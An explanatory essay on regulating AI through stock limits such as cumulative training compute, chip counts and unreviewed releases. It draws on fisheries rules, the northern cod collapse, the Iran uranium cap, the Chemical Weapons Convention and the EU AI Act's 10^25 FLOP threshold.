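# Governing AI by accumulated stocks: limits on cumulative compute, deployed model weights and unreviewed releases

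## Stocks, flows, trigger levels and limits

A stock limit sets how much of something may exist at one time, rather than how much people may add in a year. Fisheries managers try to keep fish populations above a minimum size, and diplomats have capped how much enriched uranium a country may hold. Over the past few years, legislators, treaty drafters and researchers have applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). They would limit the computation used to train models, the chips that perform it, the copies of finished models, and the models that companies release before any outsider has examined them.

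Such a rule often has two levels. Reaching the *trigger level* starts new duties, such as reporting to a regulator, but the stock may keep growing. The stock may not exceed the *absolute limit*. Whether rules like this can govern AI depends partly on facts about chips and models, and partly on simple arithmetic that applies to any stock.

### The stock equation

A *stock* is a quantity at a moment, and a *flow* is a quantity over a period. A government's debt is a stock; its deficit for the year is a flow. *Outflow* covers whatever takes units out of the stock. One equation connects them:

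next stock = present stock + additions − removals

Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips. This year its companies install 60,000 and retire 10,000, so it ends the year with 150,000. Next year they install only 40,000 and again retire 10,000. Installations have fallen by a third, but the country now has 180,000 chips. The stock keeps growing as long as additions exceed removals, even if additions are falling.

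The basic unit of AI compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures work done, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed. *Cumulative training compute* is the total number of operations used to make one model. *Installed compute* is the capacity of the chips that exist or are in use at a given time. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts often express this capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a data-center model from 2022) that would have the same capacity.

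Cumulative training compute is easy to confuse with installed compute. Installed compute is a stock of chips that produces a flow of operations, and cumulative training compute is the total number of those operations used to train a model. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s, about what an H100 can reach at a precision common in training, performs roughly 8.6 × 10^19 operations in a day. A thousand such chips would perform 8.6 × 10^24 in 100 days at full speed, though real training runs get well below that speed. A limit on chips therefore slows a training run, but a developer willing to wait can still make the run as large as it likes.

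*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the files that hold them can run the model on suitable hardware, so the stock consists of copies. The developer of an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone may download, cannot reliably know how many copies exist. An *unreviewed release* is a model that its developer made available before a body outside the company had assessed it. Each such release adds one to the stock until its review is complete.

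### When the total is the better target

Limiting a stock makes most sense where harm depends on the total. A model's capabilities depend partly on the total number of operations that went into it, and it matters little whether they ran in one quarter or over four. Similarly, a state worried about a rival's chips is concerned with how many are in the rival's data centers, regardless of when the rival bought them.

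Irreversibility is another reason to limit the stock. If regulators can undo this year's additions next year, they can watch the flow and correct their mistakes afterwards, but they can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

A yearly limit can leave the total free to grow. If the stock starts at zero, one million chips are added each year and none are retired, the total passes ten million in the eleventh year and eventually exceeds any number. If a fifth of the stock is retired each year, the total levels off at five million chips, where retirements equal additions. In general, with constant additions of A a year and a constant removal rate r, the stock levels off at A/r. A yearly cap therefore also limits the total if items wear out at a steady rate, but not otherwise.

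Flows have the advantage of being easier to observe. New chips leave records at the factory, on invoices and often at customs. Measuring the stock requires either taking an inventory or adding up years of those records and subtracting removals, and every error in the records stays in the total. A limit on the rate also suits cases where speed is the danger better, as when developers release models faster than anyone can examine them.

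### A rule with two levels

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) gives governments scientific advice on catches in the Northeast Atlantic. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) sets out a rule based on the spawning stock, the total weight of fish old enough to breed. The rule expresses fishing pressure as a rate, F, and F_MSY is the rate that gives the largest average catch over the long run.

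- When the spawning stock is at or above the trigger, MSY B_trigger, fleets may fish at the full rate: F = F_MSY.
- Below the trigger the rate shrinks in proportion: F = F_MSY × (spawning stock ÷ MSY B_trigger). A stock at 80 percent of the trigger gets 80 percent of the full rate.
- If that cut is too small to bring the stock above a lower level, B_lim, in the short term, ICES advises a catch that will. If no catch is low enough, or the forecast hangs too heavily on assumptions, it advises zero.

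B_lim is the size of a fish stock below which there is a high risk that too few young fish will join it. The Mediterranean fisheries commission uses a similar system, in which a threshold between the target and the limit serves as a "red flag" (GFCM, 2014).

ICES never knows the true size of a stock, only an estimate with an error, so it adds a safety margin. Magnusson, in *Bpa*, a page of software documentation, gives the formula:

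B_pa = B_lim × exp(1.645 × σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated stock. The factor 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, so an estimate at or above B_pa gives at least 95 percent confidence that the real stock is above B_lim.

The margin can be wide. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (DFO) estimated in its *Science Advisory Report 2024/046* (2024) that one cod stock was at 1.16 times its limit in 2021, with a 29 percent probability that it was below the limit. Under the formula's assumptions, those two numbers imply a σ of about 0.27. A stock with that much uncertainty has to be about 55 percent above its limit to pass the 95 percent test.

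Mackerel illustrates the whole rule. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) put the limit at 3,067,017 tonnes, the smallest spawning stock that had produced good numbers of young fish. With σ at 0.179, the margin above the limit was 34 percent, giving 4,119,337 tonnes, which ICES also used as the trigger. The estimate for 2025 was 2,740,823 tonnes, below both levels. The proportional cut alone would have allowed a 2026 catch of 299,010 tonnes and left a 57 percent chance that the stock would be below its limit in 2027. ICES therefore applied the last step and advised 174,357 tonnes, which lowered the chance to 50 percent. With no fishing, it would still have been 39 percent.

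A year earlier, ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024) had placed the same stock above the trigger, the margin and the limit. The change was partly a real decline in the stock and partly the result of a new assessment method, which moved the reference levels as well as the estimate of the stock's size.

ICES only advises, and the coastal states have not agreed on how to share the fish. Their combined catches generally run well above the advice, according to *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026), and have exceeded it by 39 percent on average since 2010. In September 2026 ICES found the stock above its limit again and doubled its advice, to 352,938 tonnes according to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*.

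The AI proposals set a ceiling on the stock, whereas a fish stock has a floor. People directly control additions to the stock of chips, which ought to make the regulator's job easier than in a fishery, where nature makes the additions and people control part of the removals. The dangerous mistake for a chip regulator would be to undercount the stock, while for fisheries managers it is to overestimate it. The trigger therefore sits below the limit, at limit × exp(−1.645 × σ). An error as large as the mackerel's would put it at 74 percent of the ceiling, and one as large as the cod's at 64 percent.

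### The northern cod collapse

Northern cod live off Labrador and the northeast coast of Newfoundland. An international commission set quotas for them in the 1970s and overestimated their abundance and growth. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*, the harvestable stock fell by 82 percent between 1962 and 1977. In 1977 Canada declared a 200-mile management zone, and its fisheries department (DFO) adopted a target of letting fleets catch about 20 percent of the exploitable stock each year.

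A percentage catch target is only as accurate as the stock estimate it is based on. If managers estimate a stock at two million tonnes and allow fleets to catch 20 percent, the fleets take 400,000 tonnes. If the stock is really one million tonnes, that catch is 40 percent of it. Something similar happened with northern cod. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, told the fisheries minister that fishing mortality since 1977 had been at least double what the strategy projected.

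Harris's panel found several reasons for the error. Scientists had short data series and relied partly on commercial catch rates. These rates can mislead because better-equipped boats fishing where cod gather to spawn can keep catching well while the stock shrinks. The outflow figures were also wrong. Crews threw undersized or damaged fish overboard, other fisheries killed cod by accident, and the panel could not see how the assessments counted these deaths. It called any total highly speculative but thought the losses could easily exceed 30,000 tonnes. Meanwhile, several good years of young fish kept the stock growing until at least 1984, so the strategy seemed to be working. Inshore fishermen openly doubted it, and Harris thought the scientists might have taken those doubts as a warning if they had been less committed to the strategy.

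According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*, a report for the inshore fishermen's association suggested in 1986 or 1987 that the Department of Fisheries and Oceans was overestimating the cod by more than 100 percent. An internal review did not confirm this until 1989. Scientists recommended halving the quota, but the federal government ignored them. By 1992 the spawning stock was at 1 percent of its estimated peak, and the minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year closure of the fishery.

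Researchers still disagree about how much the bad estimates contributed to the collapse. Schrank and Roy recall that the first explanations were environmental, though overfishing was also suggested from the start. The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?* reports wide agreement that overfishing caused the decline of the 1960s and 1970s, but competing explanations for the decline of the early 1990s. In one of these, from 2019, George Rose and Carl Walters argue that DFO has underestimated the role of fishing. Even if environmental changes caused the collapse, managers who thought they had twice as many fish as they did had less reason to halt fishing in time.

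Regulators can also change a stock's status by moving the limit, which is how the cod later left the "critical zone". In 2023 DFO adopted a new model, with data back to 1954, and a new limit. DFO noted that the old limit was roughly 40 percent higher, while the estimates of the stock since 1983 stayed largely the same. Oceans North objected in *New DFO definitions don't mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) that the new boundary for a "healthy" stock is 270,000 tonnes below the former danger line.

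In June 2026 DFO's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) declared the stock healthy for the first time since the closure and raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) accused the department of overstating the recovery by shifting the benchmarks. DFO had a good reason for the revision, since a longer record can support a better limit. But DFO both sets the limit and announces when the stock has passed it, so the announcement is hard for outsiders to judge. The estimates are also imprecise. DFO's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) put the stock at 2.0 times the limit, with a 95 percent interval from 1.2 to 3.3.

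### Warning time

The gap between trigger and limit has to cover errors like these. For a growing stock it also has to buy time, and how much time it buys follows from the growth rate. Call the trigger T, the limit L and the yearly growth factor g, so that growth of 10 percent a year means g = 1.1. A stock that stands at T today will have the size T × g^t after t years. It reaches the limit when T × g^t = L, and taking logarithms gives

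t = ln(L/T) / ln(g)

A stock that doubles every nine months, roughly the recent pace for new AI computing capacity, grows by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.52, each year. If the trigger is set at half the limit, the time from trigger to limit is t = ln 2 / ln 2.52 = 0.75 years, or nine months, because going from half to full takes one doubling.

| Trigger, as a share of the limit | Stock grows 10% a year | Stock doubles every two years | Stock doubles every nine months |
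|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 months | 3.6 months | 1.4 months |
| 75% | 3 years | 10 months | 3.7 months |
| 50% | 7.3 years | 2 years | 9 months |
| 25% | 14.5 years | 4 years | 18 months |
| 10% | 24 years | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |

The warning time depends only on the ratio of the limit to the trigger level, so raising both by the same factor adds no warning. Nine months is little time for a legislature to act, or for an international body whose members must first agree on what is happening. The formula also tends to overstate the warning time because it assumes smooth growth. One very large data center could push a small country's stock from below the trigger to above the limit at once, and the number of copies of a popular open-weight model can grow from one to thousands in a day.

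Mistakes in the count come off the warning time. If the count misses half the stock, then on the day the official figure reaches a trigger set at half the limit, the real stock is at the limit already, and the warning time is nil. Late reporting costs its own length: figures that arrive three months after the fact turn nine months into six. Someone who wants both 95 percent confidence and a given time to respond, τ years, can combine the safety margin with the growth formula:

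T = L × exp(−1.645 × σ) × g^(−τ)

If a stock doubles every nine months, a response takes six months, and σ is 0.179, as it is for the mackerel, the trigger should be set at about 47 percent of the limit.

### Additions at the limit

When a stock is at its limit, it may not grow, so by the stock equation additions may not exceed removals.

A limit on the stock of chips sharply reduces new installations but still allows retired chips to be replaced. If a tenth of all chips retire each year, an industry whose stock was growing 2.52-fold a year had been installing about 162 new chips for every 100 in place at the start of the year. Once the stock reaches the limit, the industry may install only 10 per 100, to replace those that retire.

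When a stock with no outflow reaches its limit, additions must stop. Cumulative training compute is such a stock, because operations already used to train a model can't be undone, so training has to end once the model reaches the limit. People can delete copies of a model's weights, but a regulator who can't confirm the deletions has little reason to allow new copies in exchange. For unreviewed releases, the outflow is the number of reviews that assessors finish. At the limit, developers can release unreviewed models only as fast as assessors clear earlier ones, so the assessors' budget determines how fast the industry can release them.

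When a stock is at its limit, whoever controls removals also controls additions, so anyone who wants to add something has an interest in a loose definition of removal. A company might count chips as retired when another owner is still running them, or push for release reviews that take only an afternoon.

### Five questions

The same questions apply to a cap on uranium, on chips or on copies of a model:

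1. What goes into the count? If the unit is the chip, a company can replace old chips with faster ones and increase its capacity under an unchanged limit. If the unit is the H100-equivalent, it can't.
2. Who does the counting? Harris wanted scientists from outside the fisheries department to review its assessments. Developers and chip owners have a more direct stake in a low figure than the department had in a high one.
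3. How large is the error? Part of it is the *unaccounted quantity*, the gap between what should exist according to the records and what somebody has actually located or measured.
4. How does anything leave the count? Wear, deletion, export and review are all possible answers, and each needs somebody to verify it.
5. What happens at each level? A trigger may bring a form to fill in or an inspection. At the limit somebody needs the power to refuse the next addition, and has to be willing to use it.

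## The cap on Iran's enriched uranium

In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran promised six world powers that it would keep its stock of low-enriched uranium at or below 300 kilograms for 15 years. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, measured the stock.

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235 (U-235), the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share by turning the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and spinning it in a series of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent U-235, while bomb makers want about 90 percent.

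### What counted towards the 300 kilograms

The deal's nuclear annex, hosted by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), caps Iran's stock at 300 kg of UF6 enriched to at most 3.67 percent, "or the equivalent in different chemical forms". That phrase prevents a country from reducing its counted stock by converting the gas to powder. Inspectors convert all forms to the mass of the uranium alone. Uranium makes up about 68 percent of the weight of UF6, so the cap is 202.8 kg of uranium. IAEA reports give stocks in uranium mass, so comparing those figures with 300 instead of 202.8 makes Iran's stock look about a third smaller relative to the cap than it was.

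The annex has no trigger level below the cap, because monitoring duties applied from the first kilogram. Fuel assemblies for Iran's Russian-supplied reactors didn't count toward the cap. Fuel made in Iran could also be excluded if a technical group agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into UF6, for instance because it contained impurities.

Waste was more contentious. When the parties concluded the deal, Iran had more than 100 kg of liquid and solid waste containing low-enriched uranium. The Joint Commission, where the parties settled disputes, declared the uranium in some of it "unrecoverable" and so outside the cap, according to RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016). The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* excluded residue from a powder plant from the count for up to 120 days, provided that Iran diluted it. Both rulings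 seem defensible on chemical grounds, but the parties kept such rulings confidential until December 2016, when they released them to dispel suspicions that Iran was cheating.

### How uranium left the count

Iran could remove excess enriched uranium by selling it abroad in return for natural uranium, or by diluting it to the natural level at home. Both are real outflows, since getting the enriched material back would require repeating the centrifuge work. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, Iran got under the cap by the deal's start date largely by shipping uranium abroad, with help from the waste exemptions.

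The agreement also tied some additions to verified removals. If Iran could not buy fuel for its research reactor in Tehran, the other parties would supply uranium enriched to 19.75 percent in batches of about 5 kg. They would send each batch only after the IAEA verified that Iran had mixed the previous one with aluminum for fuel or made it into targets for producing isotopes. Similarly, Iran could replace a broken centrifuge with one of the same type, but inspectors had to confirm the failure before anyone removed the machine, so that Iran could not exploit a loose definition of removal.

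### Why the deal capped centrifuges too

The cap can be judged against the IAEA's *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the figure allows for manufacturing losses, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in a device. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained U-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 percent or more).

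Iran's permitted stock held 202.8 × 0.0367 = 7.4 kg of U-235. Even with perfect enrichment, that is less than a third of a significant quantity. A government set on a bomb would have had to feed in more uranium, and how long that took would depend on its centrifuges. Roughly,

breakout time = (enrichment work for one bomb − work already done on the stock) ÷ work the centrifuges do per year

The cap on uranium limits the second term, and a cap on machines limits the third. For ten years, the deal held Iran to 5,060 enriching centrifuges of its oldest type. Another 1,044 stayed at the Fordow site, where enriching uranium was forbidden, which makes up the total of 6,104 in the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. Negotiators could allow more material if they allowed fewer machines, as Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains. Defense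 One puts Iran's breakout time before the deal on the order of weeks, while Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary who helped negotiate it, says a couple of months. Both say the target was a year.

AI chips stand to training compute roughly as centrifuges stand to enriched uranium.

### Over the limit in 2019

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. A year later it tried to stop Iran from shipping out enriched uranium. The State Department text in Iran Watch's *Advancing the Maximum Pressure Campaign by Restricting Iran's Nuclear Activities* threatened sanctions on anyone who helped swap that uranium for natural uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the U.S. Moves on JCPOA Nonproliferation Project Waivers* interpreted this as an attempt to push Iran into a breach. But Iran could still dilute its excess, so the threat did not force it over the limit.

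On 1 July 2019 inspectors measured 205.0 kg of uranium, 2.2 kg too much. The breakdown in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) shows how much hung on definitions:

| Form | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| UF6 gas | 184.1 |
| Oxides and intermediate products | 10.4 |
| Fuel assemblies and rods | 4.3 |
| Liquid and solid scrap | 6.2 |
| Total | 205.0 |
| Limit | 202.8 |

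If the scrap had been exempt, Iran would have been within its limit that day. A week later, Iran also exceeded the 3.67 percent ceiling on enrichment. It told the inspectors, who confirmed it the same day using their monitors on the plant's equipment, according to the IAEA (2019).

Inspectors counted the uranium accurately enough to document an excess of about 1 percent. But the IAEA had no power to stop Iran from adding more, and the United States had already used its main penalty while Iran was still under the cap. The IAEA reported a stock of 1,020 kg in March 2020 and 1,571 kg in June, nearly eight times the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues to Stockpile Uranium*.

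### Balancing the books

Weighing a few hundred kilograms of gas is fairly easy. A large plant through which material flows all year is much harder to check, and for this inspectors use a version of the stock equation:

unaccounted quantity = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Nuclear accountants call the result "material unaccounted for", according to the European Nuclear Society's *material unaccounted for*. The procedure goes like this:

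1. Measure what the plant holds at the start of the period, say 1,000 kg.
2. Add everything that arrives, say 300 kg.
3. Subtract everything that leaves, say 280 kg. The books now show 1,020 kg.
4. Stop and measure what is really there. If the answer is 1,014 kg, then 6 kg is unaccounted for.

The missing 6 kg may be stuck in the pipes or stolen, or somebody may have misread a scale. The equation gives the same result in each case. Much of the figure is measurement error, so it can also be negative, when the plant seems to hold more than it should.

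That error grows with the amount of material a plant handles, while a significant quantity stays the same. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity of 8 kg.

If the 80 kg is a standard error and inspectors want no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they must ignore any shortfall below 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. To catch that theft 95 percent of the time with the same rate of false alarms, the standard error would have to be at most 8 ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of the year's plutonium.

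Balancing the accounts every month helps somewhat. One percent of a month's 667 kg throughput is 6.7 kg. Ignoring errors in measuring the inventory, an 8 kg theft within one month would set off the alarm about a third of the time. But a thief could instead take the 8 kg over a year, at two-thirds of a kilogram a month.

Inspectors therefore use containment and surveillance to complement accountancy, which remains the basic measure, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If a container's seal is intact, inspectors have good reason to believe that its contents haven't changed since they were last measured. Cameras can show somebody moving a cask even when the loss is too small to show up in the accounts. The Iran deal allowed electronic seals that transmit their status and instruments that measure enrichment continuously. How much assurance these measures should provide is partly a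 matter of judgment. The IAEA's advisers proposed its numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

### After the strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it.

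The last good figure is therefore an estimate for the day the bombing began. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts the total stock at 9,874.9 kg of uranium, about 49 times the old cap. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it and inferred the remaining 8 kg from Iranian information and operating records. The inferred 8 kg would contain about a fifth of a significant quantity, so the error was still small in June 2025.

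The inspectors then lost track of the uranium. They still have the opening inventory for the accounting equation, but they don't know what Iran has produced or moved since, or what is left. On the day of the first attack, Iran's foreign minister wrote that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. The IAEA replied that Iran must declare any transfer (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). In February 2026 the agency reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. The images can't show whether the vehicles took any of it away.

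Inspectors can't calculate a breakout time either, because they don't know how many centrifuges Iran has. In February 2021, they lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

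One attempt to reduce the stock failed in the summer of 2026. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which a final deal would settle what happened to the stock, including by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. This account comes from *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian version of the IAEA's latest report, which is dated 13 November 2026.

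In that November report the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency had lost track of the 440.9 kg and of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. As Tabnak points out, this doesn't prove diversion. ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación para poder verificar si su programa* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told reporters his agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and by then 17 months had passed.

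The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. On 19 November four Western governments again pressed Iran to let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran answers that normal inspections are impossible while the American president threatens to attack the same facilities, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes. Whether or not that accusation is fair, an accurate inventory that gives locations is useful to an attacker as well as to a regulator. A country that fears attack therefore has a reason to keep its stock undeclared even if it is within the limit.

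### One tonne of chemical weapons agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits stocks for every member state rather than for one suspected state. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets each state hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A state may also acquire no more than one tonne in any year. Without this annual limit, a state could use up its tonne and replace it several times a year without ever holding more than one tonne.

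A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare it. Above that, the government must approve the facility, declare it and open it to systematic inspection, and the facility may make no more than 10 kg a year. Each country may make larger amounts only at a single small plant, which must declare its activities however little it makes. Reaching the national limit of one tonne in a year through undeclared production would take about 10,000 laboratories, each making just under 100 grams.

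The drafters also capped capacity, much as the Iran deal capped centrifuges. No reaction vessel at the single small plant may exceed 100 liters, and the total for all but the smallest vessels may not exceed 500. Operators must report both the largest amount they stored during the year and the amount at year's end, so that a state can't exceed the limit in June and get back under it by December. A rule on AI chips would need a similar requirement if companies could lend machines to one another around the reporting date.

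### What carries over to AI

Uranium and nerve agents can be governed as stocks partly because they are physical. Inspectors can weigh them and watch them being destroyed or diluted, and they are kept at a small number of sites (Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities). AI shares these features only partly.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Training operations | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
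| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, by serial number | Only through logs and estimates | Only the copies they can find |
| Is it in few places? | Yes | Large clusters are; single chips need not be | Yes, for large runs | Only before release |
| Is there a standard unit? | Kilograms of U-235 | H100-equivalent, approximately | FLOP | The copy |
| Can it leave the count? | By dilution, export or use | By retirement, destruction or export | No | By deletion, which is hard to confirm |

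Chips are the closest AI equivalent to enriched uranium. A chip that leaves one warehouse must be somewhere else, so the accounting equation applies to chips too. Researchers already find a gap, however, between the number of chips sold and the number they can locate. Treaty drafters who borrow from arms control have good reason to start with hardware.

The usual objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI chips have vast civilian uses, so a tight cap on them would hit hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI. Uranium has civilian uses too, but the drafters exempted fuel that nobody could easily turn back into gas, so Iran could run its reactors while its stock stayed under 300 kg. Chips are harder to exempt, because a data center that answers customers' questions can train a model with the same chips and different software. A regulator who exempted civilian chips would have to keep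 checking what their owners did with them.

The objection is stronger for model weights. The accounting equation assumes that material taken from one place is no longer there, so the theft of a kilogram of plutonium lowers the closing inventory by a kilogram. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance after a theft. Seals, cameras and guards can protect weights while they sit on a few servers, but after a public release nobody can take an inventory of the copies.

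AI also has no equivalent of a "significant quantity", the nuclear safeguards term for roughly the amount of material needed to make a bomb. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1977, but developers keep finding ways to get the same AI capability from fewer operations. A limit in FLOP therefore permits more capability each year unless somebody lowers it.

Politics may matter more than any of this, because Iran accepted its cap under sanctions from much stronger countries, and the countries with the most AI chips are not in that position. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, since the United States accepted the same one-tonne limit as every other member. But nerve agent has almost no economic value, while a million AI chips are worth tens of billions of dollars.

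## Cumulative training compute in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a threshold in Article 51 for the cumulative computation used to train general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rule through its AI Office. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training at that scale at tens of millions of euros.

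### A trigger with no ceiling

The law targets "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Its criteria include the number of users.

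The developer of a model above the compute threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking. The exemptions from documentation duties for smaller models under a free and open-source license do not apply above the threshold.

These duties don't increase with cumulative training compute. A developer has the same obligations at 10^27 or 10^30 FLOP as at 1.1 × 10^25, because the Act sets a level that triggers the duties but no upper limit. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but no amount of compute triggers such an order.

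The Act also counts training compute separately for each model, and does not total it by developer or worldwide. A company that trains nine models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each has used 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but none of the models reaches the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

A model's cumulative training compute never falls, but the model can still leave the systemic-risk category under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). When notifying the Commission, a developer may use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards, since a model with good safeguards still has the capabilities. If the Commission designated the model by its own decision,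 the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The guidelines describe no similar route for a model that crossed the compute threshold and has since been overtaken by better ones.

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model crosses the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, or of the day the developer knows that it will. Companies allocate chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. The two weeks begin if the estimate is above the threshold. Otherwise, the developer has to keep monitoring the total.

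### Two ways to count

Suppose a developer trains a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The European Commission describes two methods for estimating the training compute, and developers may use either.

One starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. For the invented model, training compute is 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

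The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak that the chips achieve. Suppose the developer runs 16,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40 percent utilization for 65 days, or 5,616,000 seconds. Then the training compute is 16,000 × 5,616,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, which is again about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

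This cluster performs 6.4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so training passes 10^25 operations on the 19th day. The developer could calculate this before training starts, so it has to notify around the start of the run. If the two-week notification period ran only from the 19th day, the notification could arrive with training half finished.

The methods agree here because the example has round numbers. For real models they differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. One reason is that training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. If this recomputation repeats the whole prediction step, the chips do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Another reason is that the formula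 with the 6 suits only dense models, which use every parameter in every prediction. Many recent designs use only some of their parameters at a time. If the invented model used 40 billion of its 400 billion, its total would be about 3.6 × 10^24, below the line.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For estimates of 3.6 × 10^25 and 5.0 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 4.2 × 10^25, which differs from each by a factor of about 1.18. The regulator could also use a large gap between the two estimates to decide where to look for a mistake.

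The Commission settled for a single estimate that, in the developer's best judgment, is accurate to within 30 percent. This makes no difference for the invented model, but it matters for a model near the 10^25 threshold. An honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 could belong to a model that used 1.04 × 10^25, and only estimates below about 7.7 × 10^24 rule out a crossing. The guidelines include no safety margin for this error, as fisheries scientists would.

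All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a developer can't reduce its compute total by switching to the lower-precision number formats that let chips run faster.

### What goes into the total

The guidelines' general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Here is how the rule and its exceptions would apply to the invented model if its developer also carried out some other common activities. The pre-training figure comes from the calculation above, and the other activities are made up.

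| Activity | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Having an older model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens of private training text, of which the developer keeps a tenth | 8 × 10^24 | Yes, including the text thrown away |
| Fine-tuning on 150 billion tokens | 3.6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Recomputation to save memory | 1.2 × 10^25 | No |
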